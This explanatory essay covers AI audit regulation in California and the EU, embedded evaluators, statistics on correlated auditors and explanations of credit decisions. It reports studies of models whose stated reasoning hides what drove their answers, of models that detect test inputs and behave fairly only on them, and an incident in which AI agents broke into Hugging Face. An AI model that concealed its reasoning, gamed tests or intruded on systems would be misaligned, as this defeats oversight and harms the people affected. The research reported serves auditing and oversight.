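These rules make a dishonest audit less likely, but only an inspector who redoes some of the work can tell whether a particular audit was any good. An inspection body for AI would need its own specialists, the auditors' working papers and some of the access the auditors had.

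### California's two laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026, StateScoop reported in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 creates an official status for expert auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register of everyone who does certain AI audits.

Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations", and how they can lose that status. The bill, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to consider auditors' expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. An organisation can charge a company it assesses reasonable market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Each organisation must report every year on its methods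 and on any changes in its funding that affect its independence. Virginia legislators have taken up the same idea in a bill, HB 797.

According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the first versions of the bill would have required courts to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if a private body had certified its AI product. A person suing over harm from the product would have had to prove otherwise. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described this as civil immunity. Such a certificate would have been worth a great deal of money, so developers would have had a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Legislators dropped the presumption. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit that followed the recognised standards, but the audit does not settle the case.

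AB 1405 has more force. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the agency to open a public register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" audit without registering. An audit is covered if it assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of the bank's assistant against the bank's own 10% ceiling might therefore not be covered, but an audit of how the bank complied with a Californian lending rule probably would be.

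Registered auditors must list the standards they use and explain why they think their methods are reliable. They must tell the client what they could not examine, suggest remedies for the faults they find where appropriate, and keep their evidence for ten years. They may not audit systems they helped to build or operate, or companies in which they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. For example, a former engineer who still held shares in a developer could not audit it. A reasonable audit fee does not count as such an interest.

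The rules on changing jobs mainly restrict moves from the client to the auditing firm. The firm cannot assign someone to an audit if they were responsible for the same subject at the client within the past 12 months. But an auditor can take a job with the client the day after the audit ends, as long as they did not discuss it during the audit. Earlier drafts of the rules would have made the auditor wait 12 months.

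Licensed accountants are exempt from many of these duties if they follow their own profession's standards. For other auditors, the agency can investigate after someone reports misconduct, and it can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond or fix the problem. The law protects auditors' employees who report their own firm. It does not require the agency to inspect auditors routinely, so a lenient audit may go undetected if it satisfies both the client and the auditor and nobody complains.

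| Remedy | Gujarat, new rules | US listed companies since 2002 | California's AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | researchers, at random | a committee of the company's board | the company |
| Who pays | a central pool, at a fixed rate | the company | usually the company |
| Compulsory change of audit firm | after three years, as under the old rules | none | none |
| Wait before an auditor can join the client | not part of the trial | one year for some senior posts, or the firm loses the audit | none once the audit ends |
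| Selling other services to the client | not part of the trial | heavily restricted | no general ban, but auditors cannot assess their own work |
| Checks on auditors | 20% of measurements, at random | regular inspections | after complaints |

Neither Californian law requires any company to have an audit. This is explicit in SB 813, and the office of its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls it a voluntary framework. AB 1405 regulates audits that happen for some other reason. Illinois does require large developers to hire outside auditors, but it has no comparable register. A developer that operates in both states could have an audit required by Illinois and an auditor who must meet California's standards, if the audit also covers compliance with Californian law.

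Business groups opposed AB 1405. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that the bill was "premature" because nobody had agreed on objective standards for judging AI auditors, Citizen Portal reported. She feared that a register without standards would lead to audits of uneven quality and create distrust. Rob Ellerveld, who heads the Transparency Coalition and supported the bill, told the same hearing that businesses depend on audited financial statements, and that registered auditors could give the public similar confidence in AI systems.

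Bennett's objection has some merit. Under AB 1405, auditors must follow widely recognised standards only where these exist, and the register will carry a notice that the state does not endorse anyone on it. SB 813 partly addresses the objection by requiring the agency to set up working groups on standards, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. But the agency could still register hundreds of auditors in 2029 without having checked any audits.

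### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers have let outsiders work within the company for longer periods. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, now had access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

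In November, OpenAI described its own arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its findings independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Evaluators based inside a company can learn things that a visiting auditor would not know to ask about. They can hear engineers argue about a test result before anyone writes a polished account of it, and they can follow a decision to release a model while there is still time to change it. The third of the four AI Assurance Levels assumes such access. Their permanent presence also makes it harder for the company to prepare for an inspection and relax afterwards.

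The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right. Examiners work for a public authority, and a bank that dislikes their conclusions cannot dismiss them. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, chose their evaluators and agreed the terms with them. Evaluators know that a company could decline to renew an agreement after a damaging report.

Auditors can also come to depend on AI companies for free computing. According to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. An entire audit at the lowest assurance level might cost that much. A nonprofit would struggle to do such an investigation if the company refused to help, although the free credits were not a payment for a favourable report. A pooled fund could pay for computing as well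 as auditors' time.

The mathematician Maurice Chiodo and others warn of "cultural capture". Evaluators who share offices, lunches and chat channels with a developer's staff may come to see the same risks as normal. They may trust an engineer because they like them, or soften a sentence that would embarrass a friend. This can happen without money or bad faith, so rules about fees will not prevent it.

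Research on accountants gives the warning some support. Bazerman and others, cited by Duflo and colleagues, argued that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat trial is evidence against the strongest version of that claim, because the same firms became much more truthful when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent about a day at each plant three times a year, while people who work beside a developer's staff for months have much closer ties to overcome.

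The sensible response is to preserve the auditors' access while weakening their ties to the developer. METR could send different people every six months while keeping its records and its knowledge of the company. A second team that never visits the developer could read the evidence and challenge the conclusions before publication. An authority could receive the unredacted report, so someone other than the developer would know what the public version left out. The authority could also limit delays, since a warning about a new model is much less useful after the model is released.

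### Too few auditors

Most of these safeguards depend on a developer or an authority having several qualified auditors to choose from. In August 2025 Amy Miller reported for the news service MLex that only a handful of companies offered independent audits to the makers of automated decision tools. Auditing frontier models takes rarer skills, and METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

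Demand for auditors is about to rise, because the companies that signed the White House accord are to hire them by the end of 2026 and the Illinois audits begin in 2028. If experienced auditors remain scarce, developers will compete for the same few teams, which may take on more work than they can do well.

An auditor's independence is also harder to protect when it has few clients. If its clients are of equal size, an auditor with six loses a sixth of its income when one leaves, while an auditor with 200 loses half a percent. Economists sometimes argue that a few large auditors will guard their reputations more carefully. Duflo and colleagues accept that this can help, but point out that recent American history suggests concern for reputation does not keep reports reliable without a regulator.

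Every restriction on who may audit worsens the shortage of auditors in the short run. A two-year ban on hiring from developers would exclude many of the people who can find hidden faults in a frontier model. California's narrower rule, which covers only people with recent responsibility for the subject of the audit, is a reasonable compromise. Its exemption for accountants could also bring large accounting firms into the field quickly. These firms have long experience with independence rules and evidence, though they would have to recruit or train people who can test models.

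Authorities also need specialists. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) gives an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for running an earlier version of the auditor scheme. Registration fees are supposed to cover the final version's costs. If the scheme cost $5 million a year and only 20 auditors registered, each would have to pay $250,000 a year, which would drive away the small specialist firms the state needs. The legislature would probably have to subsidise the register or keep its running costs very low.

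### When the auditor is also an AI

Auditors can save time by using AI tools to read logs, run tests and check decisions. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it used a model from the same family as the attacking agents. A tool built on the same model as the system it examines may miss the same things. If the bank's assistant misreads a certain kind of pension statement, a checking tool that uses the same model may misread it too and mark the decision as correct.

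*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three questions: who controls the auditor, how many technical components it shares with the system under audit, and who could have altered the evidence. The top grade for control requires someone other than the client to appoint and pay the auditor and give it enforceable rights of access, so an outside firm that the client pays does not qualify. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three, so an auditor that the authority appointed still gets a poor grade if it relies on the client's own model to find faults.

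Shared weaknesses also reduce the value of a second opinion. Suppose the assistant's developer and an auditing tool each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of faults. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is the share that each misses alone. With p at 0.2 and ρ at 0.5, that comes to 0.04 + 0.08, or 12%, three times as many. At a correlation of 1, the tool misses everything the developer missed and adds nothing.

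The same reasoning shows how much a panel of several AI auditors is worth. Averaging n independent opinions divides the variance of the result by n. When every pair of opinions has a correlation of ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ, so the panel is only as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent auditors. Nine auditors with a correlation of 0.5 amount to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8. A hundred amount to 1.98, and no number of them will ever reach more than two.

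| Correlation between auditors | Independent opinions from 3 auditors | From 9 auditors | From 100 auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Buying tools from different suppliers may help less than expected. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes. They also cite older research by Knight and Leveson on 27 programs that people wrote separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, probably because some inputs were difficult for everyone. Human specialists may also make mistakes on the files that the bank's assistant gets wrong, even though they share no software with it.

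Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent, with a human team, a second agent and the provider's logs, would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. This figure needs more caution because it comes from a formula, and different values from the ones they chose would change the result. They assumed that 90% of the misses by an auditor from the same model family shared a cause with the agent's, and that the internal team would report a fault 60% of the time. The formula for panels does not depend on those two values, but anyone who uses it has to find out the correlation.

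An auditor can estimate the correlation between two tools' misses by planting faults. The bank's auditor could mix 100 wrong loan decisions, prepared by specialists, with ordinary files and give them all to two AI tools. If each tool missed 20 and the misses were unrelated, they would have about four misses in common. If they had 12 in common, the correlation would be 0.5, and the two tools would be equivalent to only 1.33 independent opinions. An authority could also plant errors in the files it sends to human auditors, without telling them how many, and see which ones they report.

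## Explaining results to experts and to the people affected

The bank's auditors reported that 8% of the loan decisions they checked were wrong. An official considering an investigation needs to know how the auditors reached that figure and how far off it could be. A loan officer needs to know which recommendations to distrust. A rejected applicant can't learn anything about her own case from a percentage. A single report for all three would be too long for the applicant to use and would expose other people's finances and the developer's secrets.

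### Four layers

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and the recommendations. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report, while outsiders would get a summary or a redacted version. Loan officers and applicants need two further documents.

| Layer | Main readers | Contents |
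|---|---|---|
| Full technical report | the authority, outside experts, the bank's board | criteria, model version, dates, sampling method, error rates by group, failed tests, what the auditors could not see |
| Instructions and limits | the bank's managers and loan officers | suitable uses, known weaknesses, cases that a person must check, changes that call for new tests |
| Public summary | applicants in general, journalists, researchers | who did the audit and who paid, main results, faults still open, what kind of information is missing |
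| Individual explanation | one applicant | the data used, the main reasons, what would have changed the result, how to contest it |

The instructions are easy to neglect because the knowledge has to pass from one company to another. The developer may know that its model often misreads scanned tables, but the bank has to turn this into an instruction a loan officer can act on, such as "check the income figure yourself if the accounts are scanned". A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's guide to this year's changes to the AI Act, describes a new duty that should help. When another provider modifies or integrates a high-risk system, the original provider must supply documentation, known limitations and technical access for testing.

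A bank that buys an AI system is still responsible for explaining it. *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives the organisation that uses a bought-in system the main responsibility for making sure the system can produce explanations. If it can't, the organisation may need a second model to explain the first.

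Each shorter version of the findings can also leave out a caveat. An error rate of "8%, and plausibly up to 10.4%" may become "92% accurate" in the public summary and "independently verified" in an advertisement. The auditors should therefore approve the summary as well as the full report.

### What an expert needs

Suppose the auditors checked 500 random decisions, 300 approvals and 200 refusals, and found 40 errors. A fifth of the applicants were self-employed. The full report would break the result down like this:

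| Applicants | Decisions checked | Wrong | Error rate | 95% range | Refusals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 100 | 14 | 14% | 7.2% to 20.8% | 11 of 50 |
| Everyone else | 400 | 26 | 6.5% | 4.1% to 8.9% | 13 of 150 |
| All | 500 | 40 | 8% | 5.6% to 10.4% | 24 of 200 |

The best estimate is below the bank's 10% ceiling, but the range extends slightly above it, so the auditors cannot rule out a breach with 95% confidence. The self-employed did worse by 7.5 percentage points, but with only 100 of them in the sample, the real gap could be anywhere from 0.3 to 14.7 points. An expert would probably ask for more self-employed files before deciding how serious the problem is.

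The last column matters most to people the bank has turned down. Of all decisions, 8% were wrong, compared with 12% of refusals and 22% of refusals of self-employed people.

The expert also needs to know which model version was running, which months the sample covered, whether loan officers reviewed the recommendations, and how often two specialists disagreed about the same file. Without the disagreement rate, nobody can tell how many of the 40 "errors" were matters of opinion.

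### What a refused applicant needs

A bank refused a €12,000 loan to Marta, a hypothetical self-employed electrician. A useful letter would tell her that an AI system recommended the refusal and a loan officer agreed, mainly because her existing repayments were high and her income was low. It would give the figures the bank took from the accounts she uploaded, which were €600 a month in repayments and €1,900 a month in income. It would say that the system would have recommended approval if her repayments had been €450 or less, or her income €2,350 or more. It would also tell her whom to contact if a figure was wrong, how long a review takes and what the reviewer will consider.

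Marta actually earns €2,400 a month, but the assistant overlooked a page of invoices. Because the letter states the figure the assistant used, she can spot the mistake in a minute. A letter that mentioned only "insufficient income" would have hidden the mistake, and she might have concluded that she had to earn more.

### A €10 phone contract

Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Lawyers have long argued about whether this is a right to an explanation, and *The Right to Explanation* (2025), a journal article, still called the question contested. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), settled much of the argument in February 2025.

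The CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data, and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had not explained itself properly. The city of Vienna then declined to enforce the ruling because it thought the agency had already done enough. The next court to hear the case asked the CJEU what an adequate explanation would contain.

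An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the agency to disclose the data it used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave the woman for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list other scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the answer.

The CJEU instead held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must give an explanation even if the mechanism is complex. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the woman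 how far different data would have changed the result, as Marta's letter does. The agency also had to explain why its actual assessment differed from the flattering score it had sent.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company cannot settle that question for itself. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the secret against the person's rights and decides how much she may see. The CJEU also found an Austrian law incompatible with the GDPR because, as a rule, it denied access whenever that would reveal a trade secret.

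The judgment does not, however, guarantee a quick answer. It came more than five years after the woman won in Austria, and according to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the national court still had to decide the dispute.

### When a person makes the final decision

Marta may have a harder time than the woman in Vienna, because the right the CJEU described covers decisions based solely on automated processing, and a loan officer signed her refusal. The court's earlier SCHUFA judgment, from 2023, may help her. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a law firm's commentary, explains that the court treated a credit score as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA was an outside agency, so the case does not match Marta's exactly. But if the bank's officers accept almost every recommendation without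 reading the file, Marta could argue that the assistant made the decision.

These rules may change, because the European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR's article on automated decisions. In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found that a compromise text circulating among the member states appeared to have dropped the amendment.

The AI Act suits Marta's case better. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, but it need not be fully automated. The deployer, here the bank, must provide the explanation.

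The article covers only the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit and hiring, and excludes safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* explains. Other laws can restrict it. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so a fully automated refusal would normally fall under the GDPR instead.

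*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed the main high-risk rules but not Article 86, which formally applied from 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a credit system as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027, so Marta probably cannot rely on Article 86 before then. Even after that date, the exemption for systems already in use seems to cover Article 86, so a bank with an older assistant might not have to explain anything under the Act.

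BEUC, Europe's main federation of consumer organisations, asks for official guidelines on Article 86 of the EU AI Act in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It wants companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they think they owe no explanation. People could then take what they learned to a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act in each country. BEUC argues that an explanation should be full enough to show whether the company broke the law. That is a lot to expect of a letter to an applicant, who could not judge from it whether the training data were good enough, though an authority with the full technical report could.

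### Six kinds of explanation

Neither EU law provides a template for the letter. The ICO's guidance offers a practical checklist but is under review because of a 2025 change in British law. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes six kinds of explanation.

| Kind | What it covers | What the bank could tell Marta |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | the reasons for the decision, in plain language | high repayments and low income |
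| Responsibility | who built and runs the system, and who can review the decision | the lending team, with its contact details |
| Data | which data the decision used, and how | €600 in repayments and €1,900 in income, with the source of each |
| Fairness | steps against bias, and whether the person was treated equitably | error rates for self-employed people and for others |
| Safety and performance | steps to make the system accurate, secure and reliable | the overall error rate and the date of the last audit |
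| Impact | the system's effects on the person and on society | how a refusal could affect later applications |

Each kind of explanation can describe either the process or the outcome. A process explanation of fairness would cover how engineers tested the assistant for bias, while an outcome explanation would cover whether the bank treated Marta like similar applicants. The ICO does not expect every person to receive all six kinds. Marta's first letter needs to include the reasons, the data and the contact details, with a link to the rest.

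The bank can fill in the data and responsibility rows from its own records, and the audit supplies the error rates. The rationale is harder to fill in, because someone has to find out why a very large model recommended what it did.

### Dividing the blame among the facts

Feature attribution assigns a share of a result to each fact that went into it. A common version uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a game among its players. Suppose the assistant scores applications out of 100 and recommends approval at 45 or more. Software puts Marta's figures into an average application, one at a time and then together, and records the scores.

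| Monthly income | Monthly repayments | Score |
|---|---|---|
| €2,500 (average) | €300 (average) | 70 |
| €1,900 (Marta) | €300 (average) | 60 |
| €2,500 (average) | €600 (Marta) | 50 |
| €1,900 (Marta) | €600 (Marta) | 30 |

Marta's income lowers the score by 10 points (70 to 60) if the software changes it first and by 20 (50 to 30) if the software changes it second, an average of 15. Her repayments lower the score by 20 or 30, depending on the order, an average of 25. The two averages add up to the 40 points between Marta's score and the average applicant's.

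With two facts there are four combinations to test. With 20 there are 2^20, or more than a million, so in practice the software tests a sample and estimates the rest.

The answer depends on whom Marta is compared with. Suppose the average self-employed applicant earns €1,900 and repays €300, and so scores 60. Compared with that person, Marta loses 30 points, all because of her repayments, and her income is no longer a reason. Both calculations are correct, so the bank must state which comparison it used. Attribution also assumes the recorded figures are accurate. The first calculation attributed most of Marta's lost points to her repayments, though the mistake was in her recorded income.

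A company can exploit the method to hide discrimination. Many of the combinations the software tests don't resemble any real application. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that discriminated against real people but detected the artificial test cases and treated those fairly. Two popular attribution tools then listed harmless facts as the causes of the results. One of the models judged people in a German credit dataset by gender.

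### Finding what would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different answer. To find one, an engineer decides which facts may vary, such as income and repayments but not age. Software then searches for the altered application x′ that is closest to Marta's real one, x, and still passes:

minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ 45

where f is the assistant's score and d measures how far apart the two applications are. The engineer should run the altered application several times to confirm the result.

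Marta would have passed with €450 more income or €150 less in repayments. Software that reports the smallest change would report repayments if it compared the changes in euros. But if incomes typically vary by €900 between applicants and repayments by €200, the income change is half a typical difference and the repayment change is three quarters of one, so software that compared them this way would report income. The bank can therefore choose which reason Marta sees by choosing the measure, and it might prefer a reason that makes its system look reasonable, so giving her both is safer.

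A counterfactual also sounds like a promise. Marta might pay off a loan with her savings, apply again and find that the assistant now refuses her for having no savings, or that the developer has replaced the model. The bank should state in the letter whether it will honour the figures, and for how long. If it had given her only the target of €2,350, and not the €1,900 it had on file, she would not have known that she already met the target.

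### Asking the model for its reasons

If the bank asks the assistant why it recommended a refusal, it will get a fluent answer, but that answer may not describe what drove the recommendation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. Part of the model estimated the total while another part worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

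*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues on another Anthropic team, reports tests of models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The team added hints to multiple-choice questions and selected the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

Planted hints are an artificial test, but Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues used ordinary questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models whether one thing was larger than another, then asked the reverse, and looked for models that argued for the same answer both times. GPT-4o-mini systematically justified contradictory answers in 13% of question pairs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 0.04% when it reasoned first. The test would miss a model that answered consistently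 but didn't mention something that influenced its answers.

Zhong and colleagues found that even the latest GPT and Claude models seldom mention the user's identity in their reasoning, although it affects their behaviour.

The bank should therefore treat the assistant's reasons as a hypothesis and test them. If the stated reason is Marta's repayments, an engineer can lower them and see whether the recommendation changes. The engineer should also change facts that the stated reasons leave out, such as her self-employment. If that alone turns a refusal into an approval, the stated reasons were incomplete.

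### Do explanations help people?

An accurate explanation is useful only if people can do something with it, and experiments testing whether they can have given mixed results. In a series of experiments for *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked 3,800 participants to estimate the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. Some could see how the model calculated its figure, while others saw only the result. Those who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting what it would do, but people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

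Explanations can also lead people to accept wrong answers. Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked people to judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI adviser about as accurate as they were on their own (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2021). Working with the adviser improved their results. Adding explanations did not improve them further, but it made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right.

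*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, reports more encouraging results from five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced their reliance on wrong answers when checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze alone. This supports putting the income figure in Marta's letter, since she can check it against her own accounts far more easily than she could assess a chart of Shapley values.

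These participants were using an AI system, whereas Marta is affected by a system's decision. For *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita, Draws and colleagues asked 267 people to imagine being in her position, as loan applicants. Explanations made people feel better informed, and a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Adding human oversight had no detectable effect. But the study measured how fair the process seemed, so it cannot show whether explanations help people overturn wrong refusals. A bank could test this by sending applicants different letters at random and comparing how many wrong refusals each version helps uncover. Customer satisfaction would be a poor measure, because a soothing letter could score well without helping to correct any mistakes.

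### What to leave out

A public summary has to omit some things. Publishing the test files would let a developer train on them, and describing an unrepaired security hole would help attackers. Error rates for a group of five applicants might reveal who they are. Brundage and colleagues accept that many safety details should stay confidential. They also point out that public information rarely shows whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding.

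The bank's error rates by group, the dates of the tests, the assurance level and the number of faults still open should always be public, because none of them reveals a trade secret. If anything else is withheld, readers should at least be told what kind of information it is and why it is missing, as Illinois will require of frontier developers.

Anthropic and OpenAI can redact reports by the evaluators working inside them, so the company with the most to lose from a finding has a say in what the public reads. The CJEU's approach to trade secrets would work here too. The company could propose a redaction, and the authority would read the full text and decide whether to allow it. A redaction made for security reasons could expire once the company has fixed the fault.

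The EU now has a partial model for this in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which lets the AI Office order explanations from companies that build both a general-purpose model and the system that runs on it. When the office issues a decision against such a company, it must publish the company's name, the main content of the decision and any penalty, while taking account of confidential information. These rules do not cover the bank's assistant because the bank and the developer are separate companies.

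### One decision and the whole system

If the bank refuses 4,000 people a month and 12% of those refusals are wrong, it wrongly refuses 480 people. Each could receive a letter that accurately describes what the assistant did, but that accuracy would not make the refusal correct or reveal a pattern. Suppose the assistant requires an income of €2,350 from self-employed people and €2,100 from employees with the same debts, although the lending rules make no such distinction. Marta's letter and an employee's would both be truthful, but only someone who compared many cases would notice the difference.

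A good audit result doesn't show that an individual decision was right either. Even if the overall error rate fell to 1%, the bank would still make about 100 wrong decisions a month. If it answers Marta's complaint by saying that independent auditors approved the system, it hasn't dealt with the missing page of invoices.

Verma and colleagues distinguish explainability, which makes a system's workings understandable to people, from auditability, which lets outsiders assess the system even if its workings are obscure. They note that the AI Act treats explainability as important but does not specify how to achieve it in an audit.

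Individual explanations can give auditors a lead. If 30 applicants in one quarter find that the assistant misread their scanned accounts, auditors know to check how it reads scans, though they need a random sample to learn how common the fault is. Consumer organisations could also collect refusal letters. With a few hundred, they could compare the incomes the assistant required from different groups, which Marta cannot do with only her own letter. According to A&O Shearman, these organisations have been able to bring collective actions under the AI Act since July 2026, though the main duties for credit systems have not yet taken effect.

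## Who can order a system changed, and on what grounds

Suppose the bank's auditors find that 12% of its loan decisions are now wrong, above its 10% limit. They can report the failure, and Marta can complain about being refused a loan, but neither can make the bank change the assistant. Only a public authority or a court can do that, and only on grounds the law recognises.

### From advice to deletion

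The possible consequences range from advice to the destruction of a model. The table lists them roughly in order of severity.

| Consequence | What it could mean for the loan assistant |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | auditors advise loan officers to check every income figure taken from scanned accounts |
| Duty to answer publicly | the bank must publish whether it will follow the advice and, if not, why |
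| Agreed plan | the bank promises the authority a repair by a certain date |
| Binding change | the authority orders the repair and sets the deadline |
| Restriction | the assistant may no longer handle self-employed applicants |
| Suspension | the bank stops using the assistant until it passes a re-audit |
| Withdrawal | the supplier may not provide the assistant to any more banks |
| Recall | the supplier must also switch it off for banks that already have it |
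| Deletion | the developer must destroy the model |

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw or recall it by closing access. If the developer has published the weights, people will keep their copies despite the order. Deletion is the only consequence that a successful appeal cannot reverse, unless someone has kept a copy.

Auditors usually only recommend changes. The Illinois Act requires the auditor to recommend ways to improve compliance, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), but it sets no penalty for ignoring the recommendations. The EU's Digital Services Act goes slightly further by requiring large platforms to respond to their auditors.

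There are good reasons to separate auditing a system from ordering changes to it. An auditor who ordered a repair would be judging their own idea at the next audit. Auditors also compare a system with stated criteria, while an authority has to consider how an order would affect other people, such as loan applicants who would wait weeks longer.

Under the EU AI Act, a notified body can suspend or withdraw a system's certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider doesn't fix it in time. A provider that needs the certificate then cannot lawfully sell the system, though it can appeal the decision.

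### The Commission's powers over models

For general-purpose models, the European Commission gives the orders. The official text, AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, allows it to ask a developer for three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with the basic duties on all developers of general-purpose models, such as documentation and a copyright policy
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk across the EU
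- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it

The article doesn't set a separate test for the most drastic measures. An alarming report from a developer's own auditor would not be enough to justify risk-reduction measures, because the concern has to come from the Commission's evaluation, but it could prompt the Commission to start an evaluation.

Before asking for a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If a developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments that would deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This is the agreed plan in the table, and it may suit both sides because the developer can choose a repair it knows how to make and the Commission gets an enforceable promise without having to design the repair.

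Although the article uses the word "request", Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that doesn't comply with one. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and let it respond.

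As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any measure under Article 93, though it had threatened to use the article. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission was still questioning the companies in late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

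The Commission can recall a model only if it is on the EU market, so a recall would achieve nothing if a developer used a dangerous model only inside its own offices. Cornelißen notes that the Commission would not say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU.

### National powers over the loan assistant

The loan assistant is an AI system built on a model, so a national market surveillance authority normally oversees it. For a bank, this would usually be the financial supervisor. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) explains that the AI Office takes over when one company provides both the model and the system, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine.

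The procedure is set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*:

1. The authority needs "sufficient reason" to think the system threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights. An audit report could provide it, and so could a series of complaints.
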